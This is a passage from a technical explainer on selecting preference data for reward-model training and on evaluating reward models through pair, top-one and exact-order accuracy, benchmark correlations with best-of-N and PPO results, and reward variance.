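With correct labels, the model still learns most from B and C and very little from A and D. But a wrong label on A and D would push the scores 12 times as hard as the right one. A strong push can therefore come from a mistake by the model or by the annotator.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, found a case of the second kind. A reward model had scored a wrong answer 6.2 higher than the correct one, while the language model's implicit reward favoured the correct answer by 5.5. Subtracting the language model's signed gap from the labelled gap gives 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so a developer looking for the biggest discrepancies would select this bad label. Huang and colleagues instead subtract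 the sizes of the gaps and ignore their direction:

$$M_{\mathrm{AP}} = |\text{labelled gap}| - |\text{predicted gap}|.$$

The bad label gets 0.7, below the average of 1.3. Pairs get high values when the labelling model separates them clearly but the language model does not yet.

### Wide and narrow groups

How far apart the responses' true scores are determines a group's mix of easy and hard pairs. Suppose a wide group has true scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3, and a narrow one has 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. The comparison below assumes the annotator follows Plackett-Luce.

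| | Wide group | Narrow group |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps between pairs | 2 to 6 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Total $p(1-p)$ over six pairs | 0.35 | 1.45 |
| Average share of pairs ranked correctly | 93% | 58% |
| Chance that the whole ranking is correct | 66% | 7% |
| Chance that the worst response ranks first | 0.2% | 18% |

The narrow group has four times the total label variance of the wide group, but how much information it provides depends on how much its responses differ in content. Its six pairs are all hard, and the annotator mislabels more than two in five. The wide group's labels are mostly correct, but once the model has learned them, the outer pairs have almost no further effect on training.

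This suggests training on groups with a wide reward spread first and narrower ones later. When an untrained reward model scores every response alike, the loss gradient with respect to each pair's score difference has magnitude one half, so the model can learn from easy comparisons. It learns most if the labels on those comparisons are correct.

Wide groups also suit full rankings better than they suit best-of-set choices. Alovisetti and colleagues prove that the number of choices needed to recover an order depends on how often the least popular item wins. In the wide group, the worst response would win about once in 470 choices, so a developer would rarely learn how it compares with the one above it, whereas every full ranking includes that comparison.

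### Selecting sets before annotation

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun et al., 2025) describes two simple rules for choosing pairs to label. Uncertainty sampling takes the pairs whose predicted scores are closest, and maximum difference sampling takes those whose predicted scores are furthest apart.

Shen and colleagues tested both against D-optimal design, which chooses the batch of pairs with the largest determinant of total Fisher information. The determinant is large only when the comparisons cover many directions in feature space, so near-duplicate comparisons add little. The candidates in each round came from 500 prompts with 10 responses each, and the methods selected 125 to 1,000 pairs. A stronger reward model supplied the labels.

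D-optimal selection and a variant that takes earlier labels into account produced reward models that ranked 500 test responses per prompt more accurately than the other methods did, and picked better responses from among them. Their results also varied less between runs. Small batches with frequent retraining helped further. But the reward models were small networks on fixed embeddings. The experiment also used no human annotators, so it did not test how carelessness affects the labeling of close pairs.

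Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, extend optimal design to rankings of $K$ responses under Plackett-Luce. They look for probabilities $\pi(S)$ of showing each possible set $S$ that maximise

$$\log\det\sum_S \pi(S)\sum_{i<j \,\in\, S}(\phi_i-\phi_j)(\phi_i-\phi_j)^\top.$$

This criterion favors varied content but ignores the score gaps, because it leaves out $p(1-p)$. The omission has little effect under the paper's assumptions, which keep every gap below 2 and therefore $p(1-p)$ above 0.10. It could matter more in a trained reward model with gaps of 4 or larger.

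There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 answers out of 100, which is too many to consider at each step. DopeWolfe, the algorithm from Thekumparampil and colleagues, therefore considers a random sample of sets each time. They tested it with simulated rankings on two search datasets and on Nectar, which has seven answers per question. It led to fewer misordered pairs than choosing sets at random or by clustering. It also beat random selection on real rankings from the search datasets.

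Ranking larger sets of answers reduced the error for the same number of rankings. It may not save labour, however, since ranking ten answers takes much longer than ranking two. The experiments used simple linear models instead of a language model trained as a reward model.

### Sampling hard alternatives

A developer can also select from responses that already have scores. Hard preference sampling pairs the best response with one of the others, choosing response $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\gamma r_i}$, where $r_i$ is its score from a separate reward model. A high $\gamma$ favours rejected responses that score well and so are hard to distinguish from the best one. *HPS* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies this method directly to policies.

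Zou and colleagues raise $\gamma$ from −5 to 5 during training, which moves the method from easy pairs to hard ones. With the scores of the four summaries, the method would at first pair A with D more than 99% of the time. At the end, it would pair A with C 73% of the time and with B 27% of the time.

The researchers generated 100 responses per prompt with one language model and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, hard sampling raised the average implicit reward margin to 2.72, compared with 0.35 for ordinary Direct Preference Optimization and −0.80 for its Plackett-Luce version. The three policies' answers scored almost the same on an outside reward model, at 0.430, 0.431 and 0.430. In a study with 20 raters and 30 prompts, the hard-sampling policy scored 3.93 out of 5, against 3.82 and 3.69 for the other two.

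The rise in margin is therefore much clearer than any rise in quality. Training was also faster, taking 64 hours compared with 168 for Plackett-Luce, because each update used one rejected response instead of all of them.

### Filtering labelled pairs by their gap

Most evidence in favor of pairs with large gaps comes from training policies rather than reward models. Deng and colleagues combined margins from an outside reward model with margins from small policies' implicit rewards, and gave low priority to pairs with a small margin from any source. Training on the top 10% of pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses, improved win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark by 3 to 8 points compared with training on the full dataset.

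Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, split the same dataset into three levels by rating gap and trained on 5,000 pairs from each. Direct Preference Optimization worked best on the pairs with the largest gaps and worst on those with the smallest. The small-gap pairs still helped when the model trained only on their preferred responses, as examples to imitate. That benefit has no direct equivalent in a reward model, because a reward model learns from the comparison and does not write responses.

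Difficulty seems to be partly a property of the pairs themselves. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) compares 40 training runs with four model sizes and different subsets of the data, and finds that the order in which models learned to rank 300 test pairs correctly was very consistent across runs.

Some of the evidence for small gaps comes from direct tests on reward models. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, used a trained policy to compute an implicit reward gap for each labelled pair. They kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps and trained a 2-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model on them. The table shows the model's average accuracy on RewardBench.

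| Dataset | Smallest-gap 10% | Random 10% | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

The selected pairs beat the random ones on all four datasets, but the full data beat the selected pairs on three. On reasoning questions, the full data did better on all four, by 83.5% to 61.4% with Skywork.

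Qi and colleagues sort by the signed gap, so the smallest gaps are the most negative ones, from pairs in which the policy strongly prefers the rejected response. If the policy disagrees with at least a tenth of the labels, the selected 10% contains only pairs that it ranks in the wrong order. This is quite possible with human labels, since InstructGPT's labelers often disagreed with one another. The result would then support training on another model's mistakes and provide little evidence about pairs with gaps near zero. The paper's gradient argument assumes gaps of zero or more, so it would not apply to the selected pairs.

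Huang and colleagues' measure combines the two approaches by ranking pairs higher when the labelled gap is large and the predicted gap is small. They trained policies on the top 40% of pairs, about 24,000. Selecting by either gap alone helped, but the combination did best. For the two models they tested, it beat a random 40% by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard. Developers still have to tune the weight of each gap, because the two scores have different scales.

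### What happened when reward models trained on each kind of pair

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) directly compared how reward models perform when trained on pairs with a large quality gap and on pairs of strong answers. They collected responses from 30 language models for each UltraFeedback prompt and used several methods to choose one pair per prompt, each producing a separate dataset. An AI judge scored the responses. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter base model on each dataset and measured its gain on RewardBench 2 over a starting score of 0.290.

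| Selection rule | Gain |
|---|---|
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.339 |
| Highest and lowest of all 30, according to the judge | +0.318 |
| One probably good and one probably bad answer (DRTS) | +0.312 |
| Most uncertain preference (InfoMax) | +0.297 |
| Random pair | +0.278 |
| Two probably strong answers (MaxMinLCB) | +0.230 |
| Two probably strong answers (DTS) | +0.224 |
| A small and a large Qwen model | +0.100 |

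Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as too small to count. By that standard, choosing answers with large gaps between them worked better than random selection, and choosing two strong answers worked worse.

This is good evidence for large gaps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of closeness. Pairs of two strong answers have small gaps, but they also leave out the weak answers that a reward model needs to recognise. Close pairs drawn from every level of quality might do better. The InfoMax rule doesn't test this, because it selects pairs whose predicted preference has wide error bars, which can occur at any gap.

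The Qwen pairs show that a large gap is not enough to train a good reward model. Every pair has one answer from the same 0.6-billion-parameter model and one from the same 32-billion-parameter model, and the larger model's answer is assumed to be better. This data gave the best average result of all the methods when used for Direct Preference Optimization, but produced by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues blame the data's lack of diversity. In terms of Fisher information, the feature differences would mostly point in one direction, and a reward model could do well in training by recognising which model wrote each answer.

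This contrast is also a reason to be cautious about the filtering studies that trained only policies, because a dataset that improves a policy can still be a poor choice for a reward model.

### Policy samples and mixtures of models

A mixture of language models produces wide groups with varied content, but the reward model can learn to score differences in style between the models instead of quality, especially if one model usually wins. On-policy responses avoid this problem and resemble what the reward model will score during policy training. However, samples from a single model are often alike, so their groups tend to be narrow and contain near-copies.

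Generating more on-policy responses and keeping the highest and lowest scoring ones widens the reward gap, but only according to the reward model that scored them. When Deng and colleagues checked such pairs with another reward model that performed similarly on RewardBench, many preferences that had seemed clear were ambiguous. In repeated rounds of Direct Preference Optimization, training on a selected 25% of the on-policy pairs worked roughly 3% better than training on all of them.

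These experiments don't establish the best proportion of on-policy responses for reward model training, because Melikidze and colleagues drew on a fixed pool of models and Deng and colleagues trained policies. A reasonable starting point is to rank several distinct samples from the current policy alongside a few answers from other models, varying those models from prompt to prompt. The policy's samples provide the finer distinctions that the reward model will need later, and the other models' answers add easier comparisons.

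## What group accuracy measures and what it predicts

The term "group accuracy" has no single definition. It could naturally describe how well a reward model trained on ranked groups orders new ones, which developers test after training. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, instead use it to mean the pass rate, the share of a group's responses that are correct. They describe how DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards prompts whose group accuracy is 0 or 1, meaning that an automatic checker marked every sampled answer wrong or every one right. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also calculates this share for each prompt and uses it to filter prompts.

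Pass rate measures how often a policy solves a problem, while ranking measures compare a reward model's scores with a reference order. A policy that solves a problem in three of eight attempts has a pass rate of 3/8, whatever scores a reward model gives those attempts.

The names of the ranking measures also vary. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) uses "ranking accuracy" for matching an entire ranking when there are more than two responses. Other work uses a very similar name for the share of pairs in the right order, which is usually much higher.

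### Pair, top-one and exact-order accuracy

Let $P$ be the set of pairs $(i,j)$ in one group for which the reference order places $i$ above $j$. Pair accuracy is the share of them that the scores put in the same order:

$$a_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\mathbb{1}[r_i>r_j].$$

Top-one accuracy measures only whether the best response has the highest score, while exact-order accuracy measures whether every pair is in the right order. Both are 0 or 1 for a single group, and averaging over many groups gives a percentage. The chance levels below are for a model that orders responses at random.

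| Measure | Chance level, $K$ responses | Chance level, four responses |
|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy | 1/2 | 1/2 (50%) |
| Top-one accuracy | $1/K$ | 1/4 (25%) |
| Exact-order accuracy | $1/K!$ | 1/24 (4.2%) |

In the running example, the reference order of the four news summaries is A, B, C, D, and the reward model's scores rank them A, C, B, D. The model orders five of the six pairs correctly and puts the best summary first, but it gets the full order wrong because it swaps B and C.

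| Order by score | Pair accuracy | Top-one accuracy | Exact-order accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 6/6 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C, B, D | 5/6 | 1 | 0 |
| B, A, C, D | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| A, D, C, B | 3/6 | 1 | 0 |
| B, C, D, A | 3/6 | 0 | 0 |

If the correct order of four summaries is A, B, C, D, swapping A and B lowers pair accuracy as much as swapping B and C, but only the first swap changes which summary ranks first. Ranking the best of $K$ summaries first guarantees only that the $K-1$ pairs containing it are ordered correctly, which is 3 of 6 pairs in a group of four and 8 of 36 in a group of nine. The order A, D, C, B, for example, has the right winner but reverses the other three summaries.

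### Kendall's tau and ties

Statisticians often compare two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If there are no ties, the share in opposite orders is $1-a_{\text{pair}}$, so

$$\tau = a_{\text{pair}} - (1-a_{\text{pair}}) = 2a_{\text{pair}}-1.$$

In the running example, the reward model's ranking has a tau of 0.67. Tau ranges from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one, and a random ranking scores 0 on average. When there are no ties, tau gives the same information as pair accuracy.

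The choice of formula matters when the reference order contains ties. Most benchmarks skip tied pairs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) instead checks whether the reference and reward model score differences have the same sign, so a tied pair counts as correct only if the reward model also ties it.

A reward model can also give the same score to two responses that the reference order ranks differently. The formula for pair accuracy above gives no credit for such a tie, while *IDEAREWARD* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives half credit. If B and C both scored 1.1 in the running example, the group's pair accuracy would be 0.83 with no credit for the tie and 0.92 with half credit. With half credit, $2a_{\text{pair}}-1$ still equals the simple version of tau given above, as long as the reference order has no ties. A model that gave every response the same score would have a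 pair accuracy of 0 with no credit for ties and 0.5 with half credit.

Reward models with continuous scores rarely produce exact ties, but a judge that counts satisfied criteria often does. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) study rewards built from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response. A language model judges each response on each criterion, and the reward is the average of its scores. The reference order depends on how many criteria each response truly satisfies. With Mistral-7B as the judge, replacing its continuous scores with a yes or no lowered exact-order accuracy from 75.3% to 31.4% and pair accuracy from 93.5% to 74.1% on one dataset. Much of this loss comes from ties, since exact-order accuracy requires a strictly higher reward for the better response.

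For top-one accuracy, Xin and colleagues give $1/k$ credit when the best response is one of $k$ that share the highest score. Fan and colleagues use a similar rule that also allows for several equally good responses. Code that instead picks the first of several equal scores will give full credit for every such tie if the test file always lists the best response first.

### Averaging over pairs or over prompts

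There are two ways to combine pair accuracies across the groups in a benchmark. Pooling counts every pair equally, which gives larger groups more weight. Averaging over prompts gives each group the same weight.

Suppose a reward model gets 24 of 36 pairs right in a group of nine responses and all 6 right in a group of four. Pooling the pairs gives 30 out of 42, or 71%, while averaging the two groups' accuracies gives 83%. Pooling estimates how often the model gets a random pair right, and averaging estimates how well it does on a random prompt. Ties in the reference order reduce the number of pairs in a group, so under pooling they reduce the group's weight, just as a smaller group size would. If every group has the same number of ordered pairs, the two methods give the same result.

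Both approaches compare responses only within a group. *VEFX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that judge video edits, likewise compares two edits only if they share a source video and instruction. It notes that this makes the result independent of the scale of each model's scores. Comparing only within groups also suits text reward models, because their score levels can vary arbitrarily between prompts.

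### How strict each measure is

Wen and colleagues built a benchmark called CheemsBench alongside their Chinese reward model, CheemsRM. Each prompt has five responses. Annotators compared them three at a time in five tasks, and a program combined their judgments into one reference ranking. When the judgments formed a cycle, the program merged the responses in it into a tie, so some ties in the ranking reflect disagreement between annotators. These are some of the results on prompts from public datasets.

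| Model | Pair accuracy | Exact-order accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CheemsRM | 0.857 | 0.508 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.754 | 0.329 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.721 | 0.285 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.715 | 0.308 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 0.640 | 0.163 |

The Skywork model orders 75.4% of the pairs correctly but only a third of the groups. The benchmark has about 6.8 pairs per prompt after excluding ties. If the model had a 75.4% chance of getting each pair right, independently of the others, it would order only about 15% of groups correctly, rather than a third. Its mistakes must therefore cluster in some groups. Groups with many ties also raise group accuracy, because the model needs only a few correct pairs to get them entirely right.

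Because clustering varies between models, pair accuracy and group accuracy can rank models differently. ArmoRM has slightly lower pair accuracy than RM-Mistral but orders more groups correctly.

Fan and colleagues report all three measures for groups of six responses, where random ordering would give 50%, 17% and 0.14%.

| Judge | Pair accuracy | Top-one accuracy | Exact-order accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
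| Mistral-7B | 86.3% | 72.2% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 93.4% | 91.0% | 37.0% |

Mistral-7B has higher pair accuracy here than the Skywork model has on CheemsBench, but its exact-order accuracy is less than half as high. To order a group of six exactly, a model must rank up to 15 pairs correctly. If errors on those pairs were independent, exact-order accuracy would be 11% for Mistral-7B and 36% for Qwen, close to the actual results. Exact-order figures are therefore not comparable between benchmarks with different group sizes or different numbers of ties.

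Strict measures leave more room for improvement when pair accuracy is already high. Fan and colleagues developed a method that limits how much an extreme score on one criterion can affect the total. With Qwen as the judge, it raised pair accuracy on the groups of six only from 93.4% to 94.0%, but exact-order accuracy from 37.0% to 42.1%. Correcting a few pairs made this larger difference because many groups had only one pair in the wrong order.

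The same team found that a more obvious correction did harm. A judge is more decisive about some criteria than others, so criteria with equal weights don't contribute equally to the reward. Rescaling the scores to even this out, using the true labels, lowered Mistral-7B's exact-order accuracy on the groups of six from 14.9% to 12.4%. The rescaling divides by the gap between the judge's average scores for satisfied and unsatisfied criteria, so it magnifies the noise on criteria where that gap is small. (The labels for these groups came from a model's review, not from human annotators.)

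*EditReward* (2025) uses exact-order accuracy to make its benchmark for image editing harder. The benchmark tests groups of three and four images, counts a group as correct only if every pair is right, and favours groups whose edits are close in quality. However, exact-order accuracy scores a group with one swapped pair the same as one that is completely reversed. Pair accuracy is more informative about a weak model, which may get almost no groups entirely right.

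*RMGAP* (2026) adds a measure that checks whether the reward model ranks the four responses identically across three equivalent wordings of each prompt. The measure doesn't need a reference order, so a model can pass with a consistently wrong ranking. Failing shows that the model's ranking depends partly on how the prompt is worded.

### Benchmarks that focus on the best response

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used benchmark built around top-one accuracy. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the reward model has to give the correct one the highest score. The reference order therefore doesn't rank the incorrect responses against each other. Melikidze and colleagues' reward models started from a score of 0.290, only slightly above the 0.25 expected by chance.

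Models score about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench, which shows two responses at a time. Part of that drop occurs because the correct response must outscore three incorrect ones instead of one. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 93.8% on the original. If it scored the correct response above each of three incorrect ones with that probability, independently, it would rank the correct one first 82.5% of the time. It actually does so 75.8% of the time, so harder material probably accounts for at least the remaining 7 points.

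The final score is an unweighted average over six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus and ties. The focus domain has 495 prompts and the ties domain has 102, so each ties prompt has nearly five times as much influence on the score as each focus prompt.

Questions in the ties domain, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several correct answers, so the domain does not use simple top-one accuracy. Every correct answer must score higher than every incorrect one, and the margin between correct and incorrect answers must exceed the spread among the correct ones. If "red" scores 3.0, "green" 1.5 and "brick" 1.4, the order is right, but the gap between the two correct answers is 1.5, while the gap between "green" and the wrong answer is only 0.1. A policy trained on those scores would learn to say "red" more than it would learn to answer correctly.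 The margin requirement depends on the sizes of the gaps, which none of the three ranking measures record.

Xin and colleagues use both kinds of measure in their benchmark for research ideas, which contains pairs of ideas and groups of four. In one set, each group takes its ideas from four conference submissions: one strongly accepted, one accepted, one rejected and one strongly rejected. The benchmark reports accuracy on the separate pairs, top-one accuracy on the groups of four, and pair accuracy averaged over those groups.

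Which model is best depends on the measure. Xin and colleagues trained two reward models. On the groups based on conference decisions, the Llama version has higher top-one accuracy (42.1% to 41.4%, a difference of only two of the 285 groups), while the Qwen version has higher pair accuracy within groups (67.8% to 65.6%). Among the existing evaluators, InternAgent picked the best idea in 36.6% of groups and Qwen3.8-27B in 32.1%, although their pair accuracies were almost the same, at 60.0% and 60.5%. With 285 groups, each top-one figure has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so even this larger gap could be due to chance. Top-one accuracy is noisy on a small benchmark because each group gives only one right-or-wrong result.

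### Why best-of-N depends on the top of the order

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection, which involves no further training. A language model writes $N$ responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Among the four summaries, the reward model would select A. Reversing the order of the other three would not change that, but swapping A and B would change which summary the user sees.

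This makes top-one accuracy a natural but imperfect predictor. It counts choosing B and choosing D as equally bad, even if B is almost as good as A. Group size also matters. The best of four responses may be merely good, but with 100 the reward model has to choose among the very best responses, and one that it badly overrates is more likely to appear.

Malik and colleagues tested how well benchmark scores predict best-of-N results for 113 reward models. The language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven evaluations, covering mathematics, coding, factual questions and instruction following. Each reward model then picked one response per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's average score on the benchmark and the average quality of its picks was 0.87. Factuality scores were the most predictive, and mathematics scores predicted results on mathematics and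 coding particularly well. Scores in the focus and ties domains were less predictive, perhaps because none of the seven evaluations directly tests those skills.

The 113 models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. The correlation shows that the benchmark can separate good reward models from bad ones, but it is weaker evidence that a model scoring one or two points higher will make better selections.

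### Accuracy and policy regret

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) examined both best-of-N selection and policy training. They could not measure human preferences directly, so they trained ten reward models from the same base model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on data with different proportions of the labels reversed. Each model in turn served as the gold standard, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, giving 90 pairs.

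For each combination they measured how much of the possible improvement the substitute delivered. If $J$ is the average reward according to the gold model, the measure is

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{substitute}})-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}})-J(\pi_0)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and the other two result from optimising against each reward model with the same settings. A value of 1 means that using the substitute cost nothing. The shortfall is the policy regret.

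Pair accuracy on RewardBench predicted this measure moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for policies trained with PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different results. These correlations may be higher than a developer would see in practice, because all ten reward models shared a base model and differed mainly in the number of wrong labels, while real reward models also differ in their biases. The PPO runs used no KL penalty, which gave the policies more freedom to exploit errors.

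Wen and colleagues also examined which test data made accuracy more predictive. They found no consistent benefit from testing on responses written by the model they were optimising. The quality of the responses mattered more. For best-of-N, the most useful test pairs combined a middling response with a low-ranked one. For PPO, they combined a high-ranked response with a middling one. The researchers suggest that PPO pushes the policy further, so it ends up writing responses near the top of the original range, and the reward model has to order those correctly. Best-of-N is a milder form of optimisation, so the order lower in the range matters more.

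Matching the prompts also helped with best-of-N. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with mathematics results, while accuracy in the other four categories had correlations between 0.24 and 0.34. Under PPO, the correlation for mathematics accuracy and results was only 0.15, possibly because training on one kind of prompt changes the policy's behaviour on others.

Wen and colleagues then increased the number of responses per test prompt from two to five and compared several measures. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with policy results.

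| Measure | Responses per prompt | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy | 2 | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Pair accuracy | 5 | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Kendall's tau | 5 | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| NDCG | 5 | 0.655 | 0.658 |
| Quality of the best of five | 5 | 0.666 | 0.670 |

Five responses gave better predictions than two with every ranking measure, but the improvement is small. The uncertainty on the two-response figures is about 0.04. The differences among the five-response measures are even smaller and probably mean little. Without ties, Kendall's tau is a rescaled pair accuracy and should have the same rank correlation, so the gap between those two rows is a rough measure of the noise.

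The measure based on the best of five predicted best-of-N results no better than Kendall's tau did. This goes against the idea that developers need a measure that focuses on the top response for best-of-N. Reversed labels may explain this, because they damage the whole order and so lower every measure together. Top-one accuracy could still be more useful for reward models that are good in general but overrate a particular kind of response.

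Ranking more responses per prompt also takes more annotation. To account for this, Wen and colleagues simulated annotators who sort responses through pairwise comparisons and sometimes make mistakes. With a fixed number of comparisons, larger groups still improved predictions of best-of-N results, but the benefit soon levelled off. They did not significantly improve predictions of PPO results. Developers building a test set therefore have some reason to rank a handful of responses per prompt, but little reason to rank dozens.

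### How accuracy relates to overoptimisation

A policy can raise its score from the reward model without improving by the same amount, or while getting worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Wen and colleagues worked out what accuracy would imply about it in a simple case, where the score is the true reward plus independent noise and both follow normal distributions with standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_z$. When selection raises the score by 1, the true reward then rises on average by

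$$d=\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_z^2}.$$

They calculated the relation between $d$ and pair accuracy numerically, but a standard result for correlated normal variables also gives a formula:

$$d=\sin^2\!\big(\pi(a_{\text{pair}}-\tfrac12)\big).$$

With a pair accuracy of 60%, about 10% of the apparent gain is real. The real share rises to half at 75% accuracy and to about 90% at 90% accuracy. A few points of accuracy therefore make the most difference in the middle of this range.

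The experiments did not always follow the curve. As N increased in best-of-N selection, the true reward hardly fell with one gold model, but with another it fell for nearly every substitute reward model. The simple case cannot produce this decline, because $d$ is never negative, so a higher score always means a higher true reward on average. The reward models must have had errors of another kind, such as a tendency to overrate certain unusual responses. Even if such errors are rare on a test set, optimisation can push the policy towards them, which is why overoptimisation can differ between two reward models with the same accuracy.

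### Why policy training is harder to predict

Malik and colleagues also trained policies with PPO on 17 of their reward models, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT. The starting policy averaged 54.1 over nine evaluations, and a version trained on the same preference data with Direct Preference Optimization averaged 60.3.

Very low benchmark scores predicted poor training results. But among the reward models that suited the policy, those with top-one accuracy from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all produced policies that performed about as well as the one trained with Direct Preference Optimization. Malik and colleagues report results from the best intermediate checkpoint of each run, which leaves out any later decline and may hide some differences.

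Shared lineage between the reward model and the policy mattered much more. Results were significantly worse when the reward model started from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tulu model, even though both families come from the same base model and some of these reward models had top scores on the benchmark. Changing the KL penalty's strength did not close this gap. Training the reward model on prompts unlike those used for PPO also hurt results. Other benchmarks also predicted PPO results poorly. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model on their own policy's lineage, instead of using the finished reward model.

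*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs two good answers to a question, only one of which meets a particular user's needs. The paper reports that accuracy on this benchmark faithfully predicts policy quality, but the rank correlation between accuracy and results was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, with only six reward models. Six models in random order would reach 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. The older benchmarks in the comparison had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14, but that difference is also unreliable with so few models. The paper gives narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy, but these don't remove the uncertainty from ranking only six models.

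In the rubric study, too, rewards with similar accuracy produced different policies. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on rewards from the Qwen judge, using either its raw scores or the same scores converted to probabilities. On the groups of six, pair accuracy was 93.4% for the raw scores and 93.2% for the probabilities, and the raw scores were also slightly ahead on top-one and exact-order accuracy. Yet the policy trained on probabilities did better on a writing benchmark, averaging 48.5 against 45.8 over three runs each. The starting model scored 43.3. The writing prompts used for training differed from the ranking test, so the accuracies on those prompts may not have been so close. But converting the scores also changes the gaps between them, which affect GRPO but not the ranking measures. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* shows that a policy can learn slowly even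 from a perfectly accurate reward model if the model gives the policy's responses nearly equal scores.

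## Reward spread and the policy's learning signal

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but policy training also uses the gaps between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures these gaps with the reward variance. If $y$ and $y'$ are two independent samples from the policy for the same prompt, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(y)-\mathbb{E}[r])^2\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big].$$

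The second form is half the average squared gap between two responses' scores. If the policy writes the four news summaries from the running example equally often, their scores of 2.0, 1.0, 1.2 and −0.5 have a variance of 0.82. Dividing all the scores by ten leaves pair accuracy at 5/6 but reduces the variance by a factor of 100.

The variance also depends on how often the policy writes each response. Suppose the policy writes B and C 49% of the time each, and A and D 1% each. The variance is then only 0.04, because the responses it usually writes have similar scores. The same reward model can therefore produce a high variance for one policy and a low variance for another.

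### A minimum time for learning

Policy gradient methods push each response up or down in proportion to its probability and to the distance between its reward and the average. If all the common responses score close to the average, their pushes are small. A rare response may score far from the average, but its low probability makes its push small too.

A small gradient at the start does not prove that training will be slow, since the gradient could grow quickly once the policy begins to change. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* rules this out by proving that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the training objective are small as well. The policy therefore cannot leave the flat region quickly. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount $\gamma$ satisfies

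$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; C\,\big(\text{mean reward variance over the training prompts}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

The constant $C$ depends on $\gamma$, on the strength of the KL penalty, on the maximum response length and on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 multiplies the minimum time by 10. The bound applies to any reward a developer wants to raise, including the true reward that the reward model approximates.

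This is a lower limit, so learning may still be slow when the variance is high. The proof also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small training steps.

A policy can therefore learn arbitrarily slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model. Such a model could score the four summaries 1.003, 1.002, 1.001 and 1.000, and shrinking the gaps further would slow training without changing the order. The paper also constructs the opposite case, a reward model that scores one good response much higher than the rest and puts almost every other pair in the wrong order. How long the policy takes to learn to write that response depends mainly on how often it wrote it at the start. The proof for this second case uses a simplified policy in which every response has its own adjustable weight.

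A similar construction shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. Take two reward models that each reward a different good response and score everything else equally. A policy that almost never writes the first response learns very slowly from the first model, even if it could learn quickly from the second. Such a match in variance may partly explain why Malik and colleagues got better results when the reward model and the policy came from the same lineage, although other explanations are possible.

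In best-of-N selection, by contrast, the size of the reward gaps makes no difference, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

### The Pythia experiment

To test the theory, the researchers needed reward models that differed in both accuracy and variance. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and relabelled the UltraFeedback dataset with its preferences. They then trained five Bradley-Terry reward models on different mixtures of on-policy pairs, written by the language model they were about to train, and off-policy pairs from UltraFeedback. A sixth model kept ArmoRM's exact ranking but moved its scores closer together.

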